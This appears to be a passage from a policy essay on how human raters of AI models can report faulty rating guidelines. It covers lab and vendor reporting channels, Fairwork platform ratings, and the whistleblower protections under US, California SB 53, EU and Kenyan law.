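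The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when they compared pairs. When they used rubrics, they gave that answer the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer took 4.7. Answers of different intended quality earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so the rubrics apparently left out much of what distinguished the answers.

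Yang and colleagues tested eight AI graders, and every one recovered the intended order better by comparing pairs than by using the rubrics.

Length may have influenced the lawyers' comparisons, because higher-quality answers were usually longer. To test this, the researchers had lawyers judge 300 pairs in which the difference in length was reversed. They estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers' overall success rate would be only about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. Longer legal answers may be more thorough, so some of their preference for length may be good judgement. The intended quality levels are also an imperfect standard, because they came from instructions to a model. The lawyers chose the same level as the majority of their colleagues only 66% of the time.

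Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues did train models on rubrics, and the answers became more complete but less accurate, so gaps in a rubric may well affect a model's behaviour. Rubrics can reduce the damage from hurried rating, but they make it more important for someone to tell the rubric's author what is missing. Experts who read the model's answers without being limited to the existing criteria are best placed to do this. A lab could have them compare two answers, ask what decided their choice, and then check whether the rubric mentions it.

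The author may also be a contractor with little job security. If a vendor's reviewer deletes a criterion the author thinks is essential, she has to decide whether to object, just like a rater who disagrees with a guideline. Her silence could do more damage than the rater's.

### From academic tasks to commercial rating

In these experiments, researchers asked for criticism, made time for it and read the replies. Pradhan and colleagues paid workers to find problems with the instructions. A commercial rater who notices a problem may have to report it without pay, to a vendor that has not asked for feedback. The experiments show that feedback can improve labels when someone collects it and acts on it, but they do not measure how much useful feedback labs currently lose.

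The loss could be smaller than the academic results suggest, because a lab may have revised its guidelines many times and fixed the obvious gaps before most raters see them. The loss could also be larger, because someone who has rated chatbots for a year may know about faults that a worker labeling ten pictures of dogs would never encounter. Most of the experiments also checked labels against an answer key, whereas many chatbot ratings are preferences on which reasonable people differ.

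None of these experiments varied the workers' anonymity or their risk of removal. The survey by Huang and colleagues, with 148 usable responses, gives some indirect evidence about anonymity. Mechanical Turk gives requesters a worker ID that is also attached to the worker's Amazon account, and searching for it online can reveal a name, photographs and product reviews. About half of the workers said they knew about the IDs but had not changed their behaviour. Yet 80% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they thought it violated their privacy, and 32% said questions about education led them to answer untruthfully. A lab that relies on raters' own accounts of their qualifications may therefore get worse information if the raters do not trust it. But these answers concern personal questions, and workers might behave differently when they see a faulty guideline.

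A planted wrong rule could test this directly if the vendor randomly assigned raters to different ways of reporting it. Some would use the normal channel, while others could write to the lab without the vendor seeing their names. In a separate comparison, half the raters could receive a written promise that nobody would lose work over a report. This would add protection to the vendor's usual terms, so the vendor would not have to threaten anyone.

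If 5% of raters normally reported the rule and protection raised this to 10%, the vendor would need about 435 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. GlobalLogic had enough raters for such a test in early 2025. To measure how much the reports improved the model, the lab could then train one copy on the original ratings and another on ratings collected after it had fixed the real faults that raters reported. Experts who had seen neither set of guidelines could compare the two copies' answers.

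## Reporting channels that companies offer and laws protect

A test with a planted wrong rule would need a way for raters to reach the lab without the vendor learning their names, and OpenAI already has one. Its policy on raising concerns, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, the "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which on an ordinary reading includes raters who work through a vendor. OpenAI invites reports about models that produce unsafe or misleading outputs, and runs an Integrity Line where people can report anonymously and still get replies (OpenAI, 2026).

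On paper, then, raters have some way to reach the labs. It is less clear whether they know about these channels, whether their vendors let them use them, and whether anyone protects raters who do.

### A footnote in OpenAI's policy

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For reports of misconduct, such as fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people have already considered the issue, and may escalate it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI promises to tell the sender when this review ends but sets no deadline for finishing it. A warning about a medical guideline would normally count as a safety concern, so its review would have no deadline.

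A footnote to OpenAI's rules on misconduct asks the extended workforce to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". OpenAI put no such condition on safety concerns, so a rater can apparently report a dangerous answer directly to the Integrity Line. A rater who thinks the footnote also covers safety concerns would send her warning to the vendor, where one project manager may decide whether anyone at OpenAI sees it.

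The vendor's rules can also hinder reporting. Scale AI restricts discussion of projects to approved channels, and a rater cannot tell from OpenAI's policy whether the Integrity Line is one of them.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, but the vendor controls the rater's account. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says a company's internal policy creates rights a court will enforce only if it explicitly grants them. AIWI made this point about lab employees, but it applies more strongly to a rater who has no contract with the lab.

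Even employees have reason to doubt such promises. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that almost nobody outside the company can establish whether that is true, and that colleagues may draw their own conclusions.

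### Who can use the other labs' channels

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for its employees: an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote the anonymous channel's rules for employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models seem able to use it too. AIWI does not mention vendors' raters among the likely users. A rater who finds a dangerous answer may therefore have no protected way to tell Anthropic, even if an outside evaluator would.

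A rater could still write to Anthropic as a member of the public, because the company gives users an email address for reporting safety problems. But she would have no promise of protection, and her vendor might treat the email as a breach of confidentiality.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several labs, publishes sourcing guidelines for companies that buy data work. It advises buyers to test a task in a pilot before launching it, check the instructions, and set up clear and regular ways of communicating with workers. A pilot is a good time to ask raters what is wrong with a rule, because the rule is still easy to correct. However, the guidelines are voluntary, and raters cannot enforce them.

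### What vendors offer

Raters on NVIDIA's project could tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information", but NVIDIA gave them no flag for a faulty guideline. They also had to skip requests for medical advice, so they had no place on the form to describe a dangerous dose.

The project's two vendors offered different help. Wang and her colleagues at NVIDIA report that Scale AI's support team was available around the clock and reviewed workers' concerns, with trained specialists for disputes about pay. They mention no specialists for disputes about guidelines. Translated let raters talk to a human representative, had a documented process for appealing bad reviews and disciplinary action, and did not make them give up their right to go to court. Wang and her colleagues give no figures on how many people used these services, including Scale AI's anonymous hotline.

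| Channel | Who receives the message | Can the sender stay anonymous? | Is a reply promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and comments on NVIDIA's form | NVIDIA, through the vendor | Not from the vendor | No |
| A team lead | The vendor | No | Usually not |
| Scale AI's hotline | Scale AI | Yes | None that NVIDIA describes |
| Translated's appeals process | Translated | No | Yes, as part of the appeal |
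| OpenAI's Integrity Line | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, when the review ends |

The best-documented channels are appeals, in which a worker contests a decision about herself. Appeals can also reveal a bad guideline indirectly. If a rater appeals a low score and shows that the answer key was wrong, the reviewer learns of an error that affects everyone on the project. But the reviewer has to consider whether the rule was right, as well as whether the rater followed it.

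Fairwork (2025), an outside assessment of 16 online work platforms, gave Translated 8 points out of 10, Appen 3, Scale AI's Remotasks 2 and Amazon Mechanical Turk none. Eight platforms, including Translated but not the other three, got the point for due process, which requires a way to appeal and a human to talk to. Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence, so a platform without this one may still have an appeals process.

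A company can also have a process that its workers don't know about. Of the 776 workers Fairwork surveyed, 40% were unaware of any way to appeal. The researchers did not try to build a representative sample, but if that many workers don't know about the channels, many would go unused even if nobody were afraid to use them.

Appen's results differed by type of job. Fairwork gave the company full marks for management at its site in the Philippines, where it has a local workforce and on-site managers, but no management points for its online platform. A lab that checks a vendor's record on complaints should therefore ask which part of the vendor will do its work.

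### Sama's falling score

Sama's rating fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in the 2024/25 assessment because Fairwork withdrew one point for a living wage and one for paid leave and a safety net. The drop does not show that workers were finding it harder to speak up, since Sama had no points for management or worker representation in either year. Fairwork had also become stricter about evidence. Much of the 2023 score rested on 24 promised changes, and two years later the researchers could not confirm seven of them.

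By 2025 Sama had grievance and whistleblowing channels, training on how to use them, and a policy that recognised workers' right to join a union. But in interviews, one worker said freedom of speech was "there on paper but not in practice", and workers feared that filing a grievance would cost them their next contract. Between contracts, Sama could leave people "on the bench", waiting without pay in the hope of more work.

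Sama did not allow site visits or a survey of the whole company, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other organisations and social media. The sample may therefore lean towards unhappy workers. But the interviewees' fear is plausible, because Sama could decline to renew their contracts.

Sama promised two changes that addressed this fear. It would keep a worker's grievance history out of renewal decisions, and it would tell workers each year how it had handled complaints. The company announced its liquidation about a year later, so there is unlikely to be much of a record of how these promises worked in practice.

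### Nobody publishes the numbers

No major AI company publishes figures on how well its whistleblowing system works, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Companies in other industries disclose more, and AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A lab could publish how many reports it received from vendors' raters, the share it acted on and the share of senders who lost their work, without revealing any guideline.

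Such numbers would need careful reading, because few reports can mean either few problems or little trust. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American firms. It found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This correlation may arise simply because well-run firms are better at both encouraging reports and obeying the law, but it is still a reason not to treat many reports as a bad sign.

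From January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on the warnings received from certain employees of AI developers. The reports will not count warnings from raters at vendors, because the law does not cover those raters.

### One dangerous guideline under American law

Suppose a guideline tells raters to mark answers down for unnecessary warnings. A rater who used to be a nurse notices that it rewards answers that give a drug's usual dose without mentioning that people with kidney disease need less. She thinks this could kill someone. How far the law protects her depends on where she lives, who employs her and how she words her complaint.

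The main American labor law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not protect independent contractors, which many raters on online platforms are. The National Labor Relations Board considers the actual working relationship as well as the job's label, so a rater hired as a contractor can argue that she is legally an employee, but she may have to do so after losing the work.

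If the rater is an employee, her legal protection can depend on how she words her complaint. The law probably protects her if she and her colleagues write that three minutes is too short to check a dose, because they are complaining about their working conditions. It probably does not protect her if she writes alone that the guideline endangers patients, because she is criticising the product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Ed Stackhouse's letter to the Senate had a stronger claim to protection because it blamed the danger of Bard's answers on raters' time limits.

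The law gives a rater more protection for complaining about her deadline than for reporting an answer that could kill someone, so a careful lawyer might advise her to present a safety problem as a workplace problem. The lab would then receive a complaint about the time allowed per task and might never learn about the danger to kidney patients.

American trade-secret law does protect contractors. Since 2016, people have been immune from liability under that law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The rater could show the guideline to the Federal Trade Commission if, for example, she suspected that the lab was deceiving customers about how reliable its medical answers were. The immunity would not apply if she thought the guideline was dangerous but did not suspect a violation of law.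 It also does not cover disclosures to a journalist or stop the vendor from ending her work.

California's general whistleblower law has the same gap. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to someone with authority over them, but it doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that are legal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts this with New York's law, which covers contractors and also protects reports of a serious danger to public health, even if only one person is at risk. The former nurse would therefore have a much stronger case in New York than in California for the same report.

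### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a newer law written specifically for AI. It forbids developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. No vendor in this field is known to have accepted duties this strong.

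The former nurse gets none of this, for three separate reasons:

- A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A rater might argue that she assesses such risks, but she is unlikely to be the developer's employee.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wrong doses would harm people one at a time.
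- The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Bad medical advice is none of these.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the legislature narrowed the protected group late in the process. LawAI sees one advantage in a narrow group: its members are likely to make well-informed reports. But it also notes that developers often use contractors to test models for safety, so the law excludes some of the best-informed people.

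SB 53 creates two channels that anyone can use. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact the company, and the state must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A rater could use either channel, though the incident in her case would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and neither channel protects her from her vendor.

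### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would help her more. It would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees, and it would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health. Senators introduced it in May 2025 and sent it to committee. Congress had still not passed a whistleblower law for AI in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen the proposals. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

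Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find two gaps that matter for raters. First, it protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". If a rater reported a dangerous guideline, the lab could say that it had reviewed the guideline and kept it, and the rater would have to show that this response was inadequate. Second, the bill protects people only from their own employer. Gitau and colleagues worry about outside evaluators, who work for one organisation and want to report on another. A vendor's rater is in the same position, and would probably have no claim against a lab that asked the vendor to remove her.

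They propose to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would include many raters, since they often see models before release. The proposal would also define "employer" to include any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract, which would include the lab.

A 2002 law protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Two senators later complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. Protections for people who report problems at AI companies may likewise need to cover vendors' workers, or many raters' cases could fail before anyone considers what they reported.

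The bill would award double back pay to a worker who wins. In the earlier example, removal cost a rater $3,480 in lost wages, so double back pay would be $6,960. If she thinks she has a 30% chance of winning, the expected award is about $2,090, which would reduce her expected loss from $3,480 to about $1,390. This estimate leaves out legal fees and delay, and a rater who cannot pay next month's rent may give little weight to money she could receive in three years. The bill would also bar companies from using an NDA against her once she had made a protected report, or using an arbitration clause to keep that report from becoming public.

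The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has its own section against retaliation. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees of labs could lose protection, but raters who work for vendors would lose almost nothing because SB 53 protects them so little now.

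### The same guideline in Europe and Kenya

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more of the supply chain, protecting contractors and people who work for a company's subcontractors and suppliers, as OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. To be protected, the former nurse would need reasonable grounds to think she was reporting a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or public health. AIWI notes that the directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act.

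She could go to a public authority without reporting internally first. The directive protects her for going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no proper action or she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A guideline that led a chatbot to recommend fatal doses might qualify, but a rater who misjudged how imminent the danger was could lose her protection.

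A second directive, on platform work, deals with removal and with talking to colleagues. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU with the help of automated monitoring or decision systems, wherever the company has its headquarters. It has three parts that matter here:

1. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons when an automated system was involved.
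2. The platform must give workers a way to contact each other and their representatives privately, and must not read the messages.
3. The law presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls her work. The platform can try to prove otherwise.

The second part could change a lot for a rater on a platform like Outlier, who could ask other raters privately whether the dosing rule worries them too. She would still have to respect legitimate secrets, such as a user's conversation. In a country that missed the December deadline, she generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until national law implements it. Fairwork also warns that new rules for platforms often only partly cover online work.

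Under Kenya's Employment Act, it is unfair to dismiss a worker for complaining about her employer, unless the complaint is irresponsible and unfounded. The constitution also guarantees the right to join a union. If the former nurse were an employee in Nairobi and were dismissed for telling her vendor that its work was endangering patients, she could argue that the dismissal was unfair. Her case would be less certain if she had complained about the lab's guideline, because the lab is not obviously her employer. However, a Kenyan judge has described Meta as the true employer of its moderators.

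Short contracts weaken this protection. Kenyan courts have generally held that a fixed-term contract ends automatically on its last day, so a worker whose vendor does not renew her contract has trouble showing that she was dismissed. Fairwork also reports that in 2025 Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for violations of workers' rights. Thirty-five workers challenged the bill in court.

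| Law | Telling the vendor or lab | Talking to other raters or a union | Telling an authority or the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor law | Employees only, for joint complaints about conditions | Employees only | Employees only, if tied to working conditions |
| US trade-secret immunity | No effect | No effect | Confidential reports of suspected illegality to officials, including by contractors |
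| California's general law | Employees who report suspected illegality to a superior | No effect | Employees who report suspected illegality to the government |
| SB 53 | Not vendors' raters | No effect | Not vendors' raters |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed by August 2026) | Would protect employees and contractors from their own employer | No direct effect | Same protection for reports to authorities, but not the press |
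| EU whistleblower directive | Protects reports of suspected breaches of EU law | No direct effect | Authorities, and the press in limited cases |
| EU platform-work directive | Reasons and human review if she is removed | Private way to communicate | Little direct effect |
| Kenya's Employment Act and constitution | Employees with a well-founded complaint against the employer | Right to join a union | Protects legal claims against the employer |

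In most of these places, the law protects a rater most strongly when she speaks about her own job. If she reports that a stranger with kidney disease is in danger, she has clear protection in New York and, if the danger involves a breach of EU law, in Europe.

### Four ways to open the channel

Narrowing NDAs would help raters talk to colleagues and outsiders more than it would help them send messages to the lab. It could also lead to more leaks of guidelines or, if the exceptions are badly written, of users' conversations. Under the Senate bill, a company could still give a rater a frightening NDA, and would lose the power to enforce it only after she had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues would go further and ban companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, as American financial regulators already do for reports about securities fraud. Many raters overestimate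 what their NDA forbids or do not know, so a ban on wording that discourages reports would probably help them more than a defence they could use in court.

A direct line to the lab would stop the vendor from filtering complaints. The lab might object to the volume of messages. If 2,000 raters each sent one message a month, and each message took five minutes to read, the reading would take about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If one message in ten were sound, the lab would get 200 useful reports a month for that salary. It would cost much more to have a physician or an engineer investigate every message, but a first reader could group the messages by guideline and send on one example from each group.

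A better objection comes from OpenAI's policy, which recommends discussing most safety concerns through normal business channels because people need a lot of context to judge them. A rater who sees one guideline and a few hundred answers may not know that another part of the system adds the missing warning about kidneys. But OpenAI can give her that context in a reply, which the Integrity Line allows, so her lack of it is a weak argument for sending her to a project manager at the vendor, who may have no more context than she does.

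Protected anonymous reports address the fear of removal but make it harder to question the sender. A reporting line that allows replies partly solves this problem. On a small project, a detailed complaint about one task can still identify the worker who did it. A lab could reduce that risk by promising in its contract with the vendor not to pass on the text of a report, and by checking whether people who worked on the disputed task lose their accounts soon after the report. Gitau and colleagues suggest a law that would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proved another reason.

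Union representation is the only one of the four that gives raters some power over time limits and renewals, as well as a person to speak for them. It is also the hardest to get. Fairwork found no collective bargaining on any of the 16 platforms it rated. Vendors that agree to longer AETs will probably have to charge more, and a lab can then move the work to a cheaper vendor. Independent contractors who bargain together over pay may also face claims under American antitrust law. A union has many other things to negotiate, so it may give low priority to a fault that harms only users.

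| Remedy | Barrier it reduces most | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower NDAs | Fear of a lawsuit for talking | Removal without a stated reason | More leaks |
| A direct line to the lab | Filtering by the vendor, and the lab's inability to reply | Fear of removal, if the vendor can see who wrote | Time spent on unsound or uninformed reports |
| Protected anonymous reports | Fear of removal | The belief that nobody acts on reports | Harder to check what the sender knows |
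| Union representation | Insecure work and isolation | Faults that affect only users | Higher prices, and the risk of losing the client |

A lab can introduce most of the first three without waiting for a new law, because it writes or approves the guidelines and chooses the vendor. Fairwork's certification scheme asks labs to do something similar for working conditions by putting Fairwork's standards into their contracts with suppliers. OpenAI could take the easiest step immediately, since it already has the Integrity Line. It could print the address on the first page of every rating guideline, with a sentence telling raters that their vendor has agreed to let them use it.
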